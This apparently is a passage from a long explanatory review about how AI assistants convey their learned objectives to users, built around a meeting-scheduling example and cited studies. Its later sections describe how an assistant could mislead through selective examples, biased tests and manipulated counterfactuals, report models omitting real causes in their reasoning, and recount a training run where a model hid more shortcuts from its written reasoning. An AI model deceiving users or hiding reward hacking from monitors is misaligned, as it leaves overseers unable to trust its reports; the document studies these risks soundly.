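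In the paper's comparison of wordings, the software identified the sentence in the passage that most affected an answer. Quoting that sentence improved GPT-5 mini's predictions by 10–17 points. When a language model rewrote the same evidence as one smooth, concise sentence, the gain fell to about 2 points. Naming only the most important word or phrase had almost no effect. The rewritten sentence seems to have lost details that the predictor needed. An assistant could lose detail in the same way by replacing "more than eight people" with "large".

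### Training a model to explain itself

Karvonen and colleagues also tried to improve the models' explanations. They trained Qwen3 8B on about 22,000 explanations from their investigations and Qwen3.5 397B on about 34,000. The new explanations described specific causes and the edits that would supposedly confirm them.

The explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. They were specific, confident and often wrong. A weak predictor had little accuracy to lose by following them. A stronger one, such as Claude Opus 4.8, could already make good predictions from the conversation alone, and the explanation sometimes led it to abandon a correct answer. People who know a system well could have the same problem, though the study didn't test any.

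Training worked better when the models only had to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour, rather than explain their behaviour in general. On conversations they hadn't seen in training, they distinguished the edits that mattered from those that didn't about as well as Opus 4.8 did. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that this skill isn't useful in itself, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens.

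If a user wants to know what the scheduling assistant would do with a large 10 am meeting, the assistant doesn't need to predict its own decision either, because it can apply its current rule to that meeting and show the result. The user then knows the answer for that kind of meeting, but still has to work out or ask what it would do with other kinds.

The assistant could choose the most useful meetings to show. If the user thinks it avoids late meetings when it is really acting on H3, seeing it decline an 8 pm meeting from the suspect department will strengthen the mistake, while seeing it accept one from another department would correct it. To choose such examples, the assistant needs some idea of what the user currently believes, as Habibian and colleagues' robot had when it chose its questions. None of the prediction experiments described here used this method.

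## Which channel exposes an objective that was misunderstood?

Someone who can predict an assistant's next decision may still not notice that it has misunderstood them. How easily they notice depends partly on whether the right objective is in the candidate set with too low a probability, is missing from the set, or doesn't exist yet because the person hasn't decided what they want.

Suppose the scheduling assistant's user really declines meetings that have no agenda. None of the four meetings they declined had one, so this rule fits the evidence as well as H1 to H4 do. But the assistant records only the time, size and department of each meeting, so the rule isn't among its hypotheses.

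### When the right rule is in the candidate set

A misunderstanding is easier to expose when the user follows H3 (that department) while the assistant acts on H1 (late meetings), because all three channels can expose it. If the assistant asks about a small 6 pm meeting from another department, the user accepts it, which rules out H1. If the assistant explains, "I would have accepted this at 5 pm", the user can object that the hour didn't matter. They can also object to "I think you avoid late meetings", but they might carelessly agree because every meeting they declined was late.

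The assistant could also show the user how it would handle some well-chosen cases. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, tested this with a simulated self-driving car whose objective was a weighted sum of five features, such as its distance from another car. Their program chose traffic situations E₁ to Eₙ to maximise

P(θ* | the car's behaviour in E₁, …, Eₙ)

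Here θ* is the car's true set of weights, and P is a model of what a person would believe after watching the car. Changing lanes on an empty road reveals little, because the car would do that under almost any weights. Speeding up to merge in front of another vehicle shows that the car prioritizes efficiency over keeping its distance. The chosen situations are therefore contrastive examples in which the car's behavior is the answer.

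If people could detect every difference between two movements, a single example would be enough to identify the weights. Huang and colleagues compared this assumption with several models of less perceptive observers. After watching the examples, 161 people picked the car's behaviour from four options in each of six new situations. Scores also depended on confidence, and confident mistakes lowered them most. People scored higher with examples chosen using the best of the less perceptive models than with the single example (p = 0.025), but not significantly higher than a separate group of 28 people who watched eight random situations (p = 0.23).

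One-sided examples were part of the problem. People who saw the car merge in front of others, but never behind them, tended to assume that it always merged in front. When the right answer was to merge behind, they did worse than people who had seen neither kind of merge. When the program's examples also covered every type of manoeuvre, people did better than with random situations (p = 0.049, not corrected for multiple comparisons). An assistant acting on H4 should likewise show both evening meetings it would accept and ones it would decline.

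A system can choose statements in a similar way. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), people tried to work out what a warehouse robot was doing from its descriptions of its actions. When the robot described the most informative actions first, people were right 85% of the time after hearing a fifth of the plan, or about two actions. However, someone can identify a robot's plan without knowing what objective it serves.

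Huang and colleagues also assumed that people knew which features the car's objective included. Their results don't show whether examples would help when the learner and the person consider different features, as in the agenda case.

### When the right rule is missing

In practice, the correct rule is sometimes missing from the AI's candidates. In APEL's human study, for example, the 16 candidates included no correct program for 12% of the requests.

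Contrastive examples with yes-or-no answers are poorly suited to finding this problem. By definition, at least one candidate predicts each answer, so some candidate survives whatever the user says. Suppose the assistant shows the user an invitation to a small 6 pm meeting from another department, and the user declines because it has no agenda. Only H1 predicted a refusal, so the assistant settles on H1 and stops asking. It will then decline evening meetings that have agendas and accept morning meetings that don't.

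A case on which all the candidates agree would reveal more. For example, all four rules decline a large 6 pm meeting from the suspect department, but this user accepts such a meeting if it has an agenda. Asking about one with an agenda would therefore refute all four rules with a single answer. But an assistant that chooses questions by information gain would never ask about it, because it is already certain that the user would decline.

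The assistant could avoid this by allowing for rules it hasn't thought of. Suppose it reserves 10% of its probability for an unknown rule that is equally likely to accept or decline any meeting. Asking about the large 6 pm meeting then yields 0.19 bits instead of none. Asking about a large 10 am meeting from the suspect department still yields 0.90 bits, so the assistant would ask that first. But it would have a reason to keep checking after ruling out all but one of its original hypotheses.

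Allowing for user error can also hide the problem. An assistant that expects some errors may dismiss answers that were based on agendas as careless mistakes. If its best rule conflicts with 40% of a normally careful user's answers, a missing rule is a more likely explanation than carelessness.

Counterfactuals that satisfy every candidate rule are more useful here than for choosing between the rules. All four rules would accept the 12-person meeting described earlier if it moved to 5 pm, shrank to eight people and came from another department. If the user would still decline it because it has no agenda, all four rules are wrong.

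The table shows how this user might respond in each channel.

| What the assistant shows | Likely reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A small 6 pm invitation from another department, without an agenda | "Decline" | The assistant wrongly settles on H1 |
| A large 6 pm invitation from the suspect department, with an agenda | "Accept" | The assistant learns that all four rules are wrong |
| "I would have accepted this at 5 pm, with eight people, from another department" | "I wouldn't. It still has no agenda" | The assistant learns that all four rules are wrong, and why |
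| "Is it the hour, the size or the department?" with three buttons | The nearest option, perhaps "the hour" | The assistant wrongly settles on H1 |
| The same question with room to write | "None of those. They had no agenda" | The assistant learns the missing rule |

Examples can reveal features the assistant has overlooked. A real invitation may include an agenda even if the assistant ignores agendas, whereas the assistant's descriptions include only features it already considers. This partly supports the argument that examples can prompt the reply "none of these", while a list of described rules encourages people to choose the nearest wrong one. But the first row shows that an example can also lead the assistant to the nearest wrong rule. And if the user can only accept or decline, the assistant can't learn what it missed even from a revealing example, whereas a user replying freely to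 a description can explain it in one sentence.

That works only if the user knows the reason and thinks to mention it. Seeing a case can remind the user of something a written rule left out, such as the forgotten ".edu" addresses in Li and colleagues' study. An assistant could therefore show a complete, real invitation and ask, "Would you accept this, and is there anything about it I should take into account?"

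Simplifying a case can remove the clue that would show that the right rule is missing from the candidates. APEL deletes every column that no candidate mentions, which in a calendar would mean deleting the agendas. Socrates's descriptions can leave out the same kind of detail, and Merker and colleagues' robot asks people to concentrate on features it has already identified as uncertain. These choices make questions easier to answer when the right rule is among the candidates, but they make it harder to notice when the rule is missing.

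### The coin at the end of the level

A learned objective can be wrong even if the system does everything right in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

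"Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" predict the same behaviour on every training level. A single level could distinguish them if the coin were on a side ledge, away from the quickest route to the end. A coin on that route would be less useful, because the agent might collect it by accident while heading for the end.

The description "The agent runs to the right-hand end, whether or not the coin is there" would expose the mistake. It needs the last clause because "The agent runs to the right-hand end, where the coin is" was true of every training level and sounds like success. The agent couldn't have produced either description, so a person or another program would have had to work out what it was doing. Testing the agent on a level where the coin has been moved takes less understanding, but somebody still has to think of moving it.

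Someone who hasn't thought of that could look at the agent's behaviour in a wide range of unfamiliar situations. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tried this with an agent that had learned to reach a goal from one room of a four-room world but usually failed when it started in another. One group of people watched ten ordinary training runs, and another watched ten runs containing moments when the agent strongly favoured one action. A third group watched runs in which the researchers steered the agent to varied places before letting it act on its own. Despite the paper's title, these runs were examples of behaviour, not counterfactual explanations in the sense used here.

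Everyone then saw the agent start in the unfamiliar room and chose which of three videos showed what it did next. Random guessing would have been right 33% of the time. People who had watched the varied runs were right 36% of the time, compared with 15% of the time for those who had watched the runs with strong preferences and 4% for those who had watched the ordinary runs. The methods did not differ significantly on a separate task, predicting whether the agent would succeed.

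Each group had only ten people on the first task, and 36% is a poor score, but the low scores in the other groups are more informative. One of the wrong videos showed an agent that always succeeded, and people who had seen only successful training runs probably expected it to. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that did well in one situation would do well everywhere. Anyone who watched the CoinRun agent only on its training levels could have made the same mistake.

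### Describing a reward function

If a system's objective is a reward function with named features, it can show people the features and their weights. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared a broad range of ways to explain such functions. Giving people direct information about the reward worked well for both simple and complex functions. Abstractions, which group related features, were the next most effective. Reward functions with more features were harder to understand, and giving people all or nearly all of the reward information increased their workload.

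This is encouraging for verbal descriptions, but a person who knows the weights may still not know what the system will do. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, tested four measures of how closely a person's understanding matches a system's reward function and found that they reflected two separate components. One is whether the person's features and weights match the system's, and the other is whether the resulting behaviour matches.

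The difference can matter even for a simple rule. Suppose the assistant gives lateness and size a weight of 0.6 each and declines a meeting when the total reaches 1. A user who dislikes both late meetings and large ones might approve the rule because it includes both features and weights them equally. But the assistant would accept a small 8 pm meeting, which scores only 0.6. Showing this decision to the user would expose the mistake.

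Abstractions reduce the workload but can hide mistakes. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, generated them automatically by maximising

I(Y; Z) − β · I(X; Z)

X stands for the features of a situation, Y for its reward and Z for the group the abstraction puts it in. The first term measures how much the group reveals about the reward, and the second measures how much detail the group retains about the features. Raising β gives a simpler explanation by grouping together situations with similar rewards. In experiments across two settings, more complex abstractions were associated with higher workload. Abstractions that predicted the reward less accurately were associated with a poorer understanding of the features, but with worse predictions of behaviour in only one setting.

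If the department changed a meeting's score only slightly, a simple abstraction would probably group that department's meetings with the others. This would usually spare the user an unimportant detail. But if the assistant should ignore the department, the abstraction would hide the mistake the user needs to find.

Many learned reward functions are neural networks, which have no short list of named weights. For these, *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) pairs part of a system's actual path with an alternative path from the same starting point and shows the average reward for each. If a car scores 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards another lane, a person might infer that the reward function penalises swerving, or that it penalises getting close to the other lane, because one pair of paths can't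 distinguish the two.

Wehner and colleagues tested the method on a reward function learned from demonstrations in a simulated burning building, where a player has to rescue people and reduce the fire. No people took part in the test. Instead, they trained a second neural network on 800 pairs of paths and had it predict the rewards for new ones. Its predictions correlated with the real rewards at 0.60 at most, so it learned part of the reward function but missed a lot. It tended to learn the most from pairs with large differences in reward.

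The second network also received 46 features that the researchers had designed by hand, so it could learn about the reward only through things they had thought to measure. The same limitation keeps the assistant from learning about agendas. Wehner and colleagues studied only one reward function in one environment, and a network's ability to predict rewards is weak evidence that a person would recognise a faulty reward function.

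### Giving the system a test

The person can also question the system. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) proposes something like a driving test for robots, which aims to use the fewest questions that would show whether a robot's objective leads it to behave acceptably by the person's standards.

Suppose the person prefers movement A to movement B. A robot with weights w′ agrees if

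w′ · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0

where Φ adds up each feature over a movement, usually with less weight on later steps. Each comparison rules out some sets of weights. The program collects enough comparisons to rule out every objective that could lead to bad behaviour in the chosen environment, then removes the redundant ones. In one small grid world with a goal and some water, two comparisons are enough. One checks that the robot would rather reach the goal than keep wandering on land, and the other that it would rather cross land than water.

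Checking an objective can take fewer questions than learning it. If the user follows H1 and the assistant follows one of the four rules, one case is enough to check whether the assistant has the same rule, because H1 is the only one under which a small 6 pm meeting from another department is declined. Finding out which rule a user follows takes 1.9 questions on average.

A user who knows that agendas matter can also expose the missing rule with a test, by giving the assistant two invitations that differ only in whether they have an agenda. Because the assistant ignores agendas, it will give the same answer to both and get one wrong. The test works even if the assistant has never thought of agendas, because the user supplies that idea by choosing the cases.

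People often can't state their objective precisely enough to write such a test. In that case, Brown and colleagues first ask them for preferences between movements, then build a test from the answers. In a driving simulation with an artificial user, the best tests classified every objective correctly, and one of them used only six questions, chosen from 100 earlier preferences. In a pilot with real people's preferences, the resulting test was 72% accurate. People's mistakes may account for some of this drop, and their preferences may also have depended on things the features didn't capture.

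Brown and colleagues also prove that two test environments can be enough to cover every environment with the same situations and rewards. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the person values a particular situation at 0.7. In both environments, the robot can stay in that situation or take a gamble that leads to either the best situation or the worst. The chance of reaching the best is slightly below 70% in one environment, where the robot should stay, and slightly above 70% in the other, where it should gamble. The robot has to make both choices for every situation except the best and worst. If it always chooses correctly, its rewards must be close to the person's. However, the tester has to know exactly how much the person values each situation and be able to build any environment.

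The choice of environment matters because Brown and colleagues define alignment by how the robot behaves in it. The CoinRun agent would pass an alignment test, or come close, on the training levels, where running to the end always leads to the coin. A test for coin-seeking needs levels with the coin elsewhere.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how well a reward function matches a person's ranking of different behaviours. This would help detect a faulty reward function only if some of those behaviours expose the fault.

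### When the person has no preference yet

A test of the system doesn't help someone who doesn't know what they want. A user who has never considered whether agendas matter could answer a question about them almost at random, and the assistant might then treat the answer as a settled preference.

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that people often form preferences during a conversation. Its model of this process, CoPref, distinguishes features that people can judge straight away, features they need to see in examples, and features they can judge only after a technical explanation. Price might belong to the first group, while a choice between two unfamiliar fabrics might need an explanation.

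They tested this with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. None of them could state a preference for all ten without help. Of the participants, 56% asked for only one kind of help and the rest used both. They went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for explanations.

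These figures don't show that examples work better, because people chose which kind of help to get and may have asked for explanations about harder features. Saracay and colleagues also counted any written preference as a success, so the study doesn't show whether people understood the choice or would have given the same answer a week later. CoPref assumes, for simplicity, that people never change a preference once formed.

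The kind of help people needed with a feature varied from person to person, except for gender, which everyone treated the same way. People rarely asked for explanations, and when they did, it was mostly for a few features, such as shoulder style. An assistant therefore can't decide in advance which channel suits a feature, but it can offer a choice. For example, it could offer to show the user two past invitations, one with an agenda and one without, or to explain how it would use information about agendas. The user should also be able to answer "I'm not sure."

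Saracay and colleagues then used CoPref to simulate shoppers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received all of a shopper's preferences at the start. Shoppers whose preferences were still incomplete ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time after five turns of conversation with the model. In some of these failures, the model had recommended the right item, but the shopper still didn't know enough to recognise it.

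### Questions can make people check less

When an AI assistant asks clarifying questions, this can also affect whether people notice its mistakes afterwards. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. For half, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before answering. Each person received three answers, two of which broke one of the requirements they had been given.

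For example, one task was to get a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install it themselves, then recommend a lock that suited their answer but would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
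| Named the mistake when asking for changes | 38% | 30% |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the last was not. People who had answered questions also felt the assistant understood them better, and they saw less need to double-check its answers. Their general trust in the assistant was about the same.

The effect was strongest for the parts of the decision that the questions had covered. When the mistake was in one of those parts, people accepted the answer 60% of the time and named the mistake 23% of the time, compared with 43% and 37% when it was elsewhere. People may have felt they had already dealt with the topics they had discussed. But those parts of the answer also reflected their stated preferences, which could have made them more convincing. Zheng and colleagues can't separate the two explanations.

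The mistakes in this study broke requirements shown on the screen, so they should have been easier to spot than a misunderstood objective. The decisions were hypothetical, though, and people might check more carefully when spending their own money. Even so, the results suggest that a good question about one feature can make other mistakes harder to notice. If the assistant asks whether the user minds late meetings and then moves everything to the morning, the user may be pleased that it listened and not notice that half the meetings still have no agenda.

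Zheng and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, prompting people to check the assistant's answer against their requirements. For the scheduling assistant, a good prompt would be a real invitation on which all its remaining rules agree, because its earlier questions covered only the points on which those rules differed.

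## Which channel is hardest to make misleading?

Suppose the user declines only meetings that are both late and large (H4), while the assistant declines every late meeting (H1). The two rules differ on small late meetings. A faulty assistant, or a developer who wants the user's approval, could hide this difference from the user without lying.

### Lies, omissions and invited mistakes

An assistant can mislead with a false statement, with a true statement that leaves out what matters, or with a true statement from which the user draws the wrong conclusion. The table shows how this assistant could do each when it acts on H1 and explains why it declined a large evening meeting.

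| | Examples | Counterfactual explanation | Verbal description |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Shows a small 6 pm meeting as accepted | "I would have accepted it with four people" | "I accept small evening meetings" |
| True but selective | Shows only large meetings, with the evening ones declined and the morning ones accepted | "I would have accepted it at 5 pm" | "I decline meetings that are both late and large" |
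| True but inviting a wrong inference | Shows a declined 8 pm meeting of 12 people next to an accepted 3 pm meeting of four | "I would have accepted it at 5 pm with four people" | "All four meetings you declined were large" |

Everything in the "selective" row would also be true of an assistant that followed H4, so the user has nothing to object to. In the bottom row, the assistant mentions size, which it ignores when it decides, and the user assumes that size matters. An honest assistant could accidentally cause this mistake by mentioning something irrelevant.

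### Why examples look safer

The argument for examples is that the user can check them by running the system. It needs four premises:

- **An example makes a definite claim.** The assistant either accepts a particular 6 pm meeting or it doesn't. "I avoid late meetings" could mean all of them or most of them.
- **Someone other than the assistant can run it on the same input.** This is easy for a program on the user's own computer and harder for a company's remote service.
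- **The run shows how the assistant will behave later.** It won't if the company updates the software next week, or if the assistant can tell a test from a real invitation.
- **The cases on display are a fair guide to the rest.** Without this, the user knows only that the assistant told the truth about a few meetings.

In their work on language models, Karvonen and colleagues treated the measured effect of editing a conversation as the truth, but they didn't treat written explanations that way, however compelling. Because a model's replies vary, they sampled 30 replies for each version of a conversation in their evaluations. A user who ran a language model only once could mistake an unusual reply for a lie.

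The premise about fair display is the weak one, because an assistant that picks its own examples can make that premise false while the other premises remain true.

A contrastive example can also mislead the user about whether the assistant is undecided between two hypotheses. Asking about a case implies that it is, but running the assistant on that case reveals only the rule it is acting on. An assistant that had already settled on H1 could ask about a small evening meeting, ignore the answer and still seem open-minded. To detect this, the user would have to answer and then check whether the assistant's behaviour changed.

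A counterfactual explanation is partly protected in the same way, since the user can move the meeting to 5 pm and run the assistant again, but that doesn't show whether a smaller change would have worked. A verbal reason for one decision is the least protected, because repeating the decision gives the same output whether the reason was true or false.

### What unverifiable words can convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that when a speaker can make statements without effort or penalty and nobody can verify them, how much a listener can learn depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's.

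Suppose the assistant knows how often its decisions are right, and any figure from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The user wants to hand over the same percentage of their calendar, so 60% if the assistant is right 60% of the time. The developer profits from delegation and has built the assistant to aim for a share 10 percentage points higher. If the user believed exact figures, the assistant would inflate them, so the user can't take them at face value.

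In the standard version of the model, the penalty for missing a target grows with the square of the gap. This assistant can then credibly convey only whether its accuracy is above or below 30%. The user hands over 65% of the calendar if it is above and 15% if it is below. At an accuracy of exactly 30%, the assistant would like 40%, which is equally far from both allocations, so it has nothing to gain from sending the wrong message. If it aimed 25 points or more above the user's target, nothing it said would be informative.

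In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows about the speaker's bias and allows for it, so the bias makes messages vague but doesn't create false beliefs. Real users may not know that the assistant is biased, or may know and still believe what it says.

### Reasons that omit the real cause

Language models can give misleading reasons even when nobody has given them a motive. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reordered the options in sample questions so that the right answer was always "A". *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option the pattern favoured, but never mentioned the reordering in their written reasoning. When the pattern led them to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

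Models trained to reason at length did better, but still not well. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

When a model explains its answer afterwards, it may almost never mention what influenced that answer. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), each question came with a sentence saying, for instance, that an expert had concluded a particular wrong option was correct. The sentence made models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Three of the four models attributed their answer to the sentence in at most 1.8% of their explanations, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

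Some explanations replace the real cause with a false one. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting a reason into a model's private reasoning so that it would leave an expected item out of its answer. In one illustration, the question was about the 20th century, and Einstein appeared in about 99% of answers without the insertion. When the inserted thought concerned the use of Einstein's name in pseudoscience, the model left him out and said this was because most of his work predated the 20th century.

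Bigger models still often fail to mention what changed their answers. Karvonen and colleagues looked at questions where a planted cue had changed Qwen3.5 397B's answer. The model never named the cue when it was a user's opinion about a personal dispute, and named it 38% of the time when it was a hint in an exam question. Training models to explain themselves doesn't reliably fix this, since the trained explanations described earlier misled the stronger predictors.

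In each of these studies, the researchers discovered the omission by changing the input and rerunning the model. Reading the explanations more carefully would not have revealed it.

### What happens when training penalises the words

A developer might try to fix a model's bad behaviour by penalising it for writing about that behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google did this by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a good grade without properly doing the task) also applied to the model's written reasoning.

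According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model left 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't admit would have risen from 11 to 46. Those it admitted would have fallen from 89 to 80, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving.

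This was one small run, and Google didn't use it for any released model. But in a comparable run after Google removed the pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty was probably the cause.

A user's reactions could have a similar effect on an assistant that learns from them. If the user complains whenever the assistant says "I declined because of the department", it may learn to give another reason while still following the same rule. Complaining about the decision is safer, because the assistant has to change its decisions to avoid the complaint, though it might change them only for meetings like the ones the user sees.

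### Deceptive explanations persuade people

False reasons would matter less if people could tell they were false. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 Americans to rate how likely 20 news headlines or trivia statements were to be true. After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. About half the verdicts were wrong.

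Wrong verdicts influenced people more when they came with explanations, and the deceptive explanations were more persuasive than the honest ones. Scoring well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind didn't reliably protect people. People found explanations less credible when they didn't logically support the verdict, so some people were paying attention to the argument.

One printed example casts some doubt on the materials. The researchers classed "The black box in a plane is black" as true. The explanation they counted as deceptive was that the box is bright orange so that searchers can find it, but flight recorders really are orange. If other items had similar errors, some of the "deceptive" explanations may have persuaded people because they were correct.

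The AI also made claims about the world rather than about its own rules, and participants could not run anything to test those claims. The study is therefore best read as a warning about users who accept an assistant's reasons without checking them.

### What a sceptical user would infer from silence

An assistant that can't fake outputs can still choose which ones to show. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) explains why that choice may not help it mislead. In the paper's model, a seller can prove facts about a product or stay silent, but can't lie. Buyers assume that a silent seller has something to hide. Sellers of the best products therefore reveal their quality, which makes the remaining silent sellers look worse, so the next best reveal theirs too. This continues until only sellers of the worst products have no reason to speak, and buyers can infer the quality of those products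 from the silence.

The calendar has eight kinds of meeting. If the assistant shows its decisions on six of them and omits both kinds of small evening meeting, a sceptical user will suspect that it gets those wrong, because an assistant that got them right would have had good reason to show them.

This works because the user knows what is missing. With a real calendar, the user has no list of everything that might matter, such as the agenda or who sent the invitation. They also can't tell whether the assistant left a case out to conceal something or to save time. Milgrom's argument is therefore a good reason to agree in advance on the kinds of case an assistant must show. It gives much less protection when the assistant chooses what to show.

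### Why people trust a choice of examples

People are often less suspicious than Milgrom's buyers. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, modelled a learner who assumes that a teacher picked the examples to be helpful. Writing h for a hypothesis and d for an example, their model has two parts:

P(teacher shows d | h) ∝ P(learner believes h | d)

P(learner believes h | d) ∝ P(teacher shows d | h) · P(h)

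The teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to the right hypothesis, and the learner interprets the examples with that in mind. In one experiment, people guessed the edges of a hidden rectangle from points inside it. When they knew a teacher had chosen the points, they tended to infer a rectangle with its corners at those points.

*Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu et al., 2023) shows the same reasoning in programming by example, where software is the learner. Suppose someone gives the string "01" to illustrate a pattern. They could mean some zeros followed by exactly one 1, or some zeros followed by any number of 1s, including none. If the software takes the example at face value, the two patterns are equally likely. But someone who meant the looser pattern could have given "00", which only that pattern allows. After one round of this reasoning, the stricter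 pattern has a probability of 74%.

This is a sensible way to learn from someone helpful. Pu and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people needed longer to convey their meaning to software that took examples at face value. But the same reasoning makes selective examples more misleading when the teacher is unhelpful.

Suppose the user thinks the assistant's four possible rules are equally likely, then sees it decline a large 8 pm meeting from another department. A user who takes this example at face value will rule out H3 and put the other rules at 33% each. A user who assumes the assistant chose the example to be informative will put H4 at 38%. If the assistant minded only the hour, it could have shown a small evening meeting, which would have made that clear.

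An assistant acting on H1 could mislead the user by repeatedly showing genuine decisions about large evening meetings from other departments. If the user treats each example as a fresh attempt to be helpful, their probability for H4 reaches 59% after five examples. It would still be 33% if they took the examples at face value.

### When nobody intends to mislead

Selecting examples can create a false impression even when the teacher is honest. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studies neurons in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. A neuron is a unit whose value changes with the text. Researchers often guess what a neuron responds to by looking at the sentences that give it the highest values.

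In a collection of online questions, the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron all asked about the meaning of a song. In a set drawn from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who looked at just one collection could have reached a clear but mistaken account of the neuron.

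The team then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing how the software had chosen them. Two people independently found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top-ranked sentences for individual neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. They found patterns about as often (82%) when the software ranked sentences by a random combination of neurons. A typical neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

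The researchers suggest that similar sentences lie close together in BERT's internal representation, so the sentences from a single collection that rank highest for a neuron tend to resemble each other. The examples are accurate and share a real pattern, but that pattern describes one part of the collection, not the neuron as a whole.

An assistant's most confident decisions could mislead in the same way. If this user's large meetings are mostly in the evening, an assistant that decides only by the hour will usually be refusing large meetings in its clearest refusals too. Showing decisions from a different period, or from a colleague's calendar, would help. Bolukbasi and colleagues likewise recommend testing an interpretation on more than one dataset.

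### A test that the user knows is easy

Even a user who knows exactly how a test works can make decisions that suit its designer. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) considered a sender who designs an investigation but can't hide or alter the result, such as a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge.

Suppose the user thinks there is a 30% chance that the assistant has learned the right rule, and will approve it if the chance is at least 50%. A thorough test would pass only assistants with the right rule, so the developer could expect approval 30% of the time.

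The developer instead chooses meetings on which the right rule always passes and a wrong rule passes three times in seven. The overall chance of passing is now

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

Half of the assistants that pass have the right rule, which is just enough for the user to approve. The easier test doubles the approval rate, but half the approvals are mistakes. The user has no false beliefs, because they know that an assistant that passes is only 50% likely to have the right rule.

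So publishing the test and reporting every result honestly isn't enough, because the developer still benefits from choosing the cases. A user who could commission a different test would want one that included small evening meetings.

### Counterfactuals that conceal easier changes

Counterfactual explanations are open to a subtler kind of selection because a search program usually chooses them. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) that a model's owner can exploit this. They imagined an auditor who compares how much two groups would have to change to get a good decision. The model looks fair if the average changes are similar.

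Many search programs start from the original case and adjust it step by step, so they can get stuck on a change that works but isn't the smallest. Slack and colleagues trained neural networks for which these searches found changes of similar size for both groups. When they slightly altered the favoured group's cases before searching, the searches found much easier changes. In one loan example, they altered a man's age by half a year.

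The largest effect was in a dataset about violent crime, where the model predicted whether a community was at high risk. The average change needed to alter the prediction was 35.7 for mostly black communities and 35.3 for others. After the small alteration, the figure for the others fell to 1.8, about a twentieth of its original size. Across the other methods and datasets, the alteration made the needed change 1.8 to 4.5 times smaller. The models were usually about as accurate as ordinary ones.

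An auditor who tested one of these counterfactuals by running the model would normally have found that it worked. The counterfactual was misleading because it suggested that a much easier change wouldn't work. Checking the output doesn't expose this, but searching again from other starting points might. In one test, adding random noise to the starting point nearly eliminated the advantage but reduced accuracy somewhat. Using fewer features or a smaller model also made the manipulation harder.

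The owner also had to know which search program the auditor would use. Keeping it secret might help, but Slack and colleagues note that auditors often publish their methods for good reasons. They attacked only neural networks. For a rule as simple as H1, a user could find every nearest change by hand.

### How many cases does someone have to check?

Suppose the assistant states a rule, and its behaviour departs from that rule on a share s of cases. If a user checks n cases at random, the chance that none of them shows the difference is (1 − s)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the user needs

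n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − s)

| Share of cases that differ | Random checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 25% | 11 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

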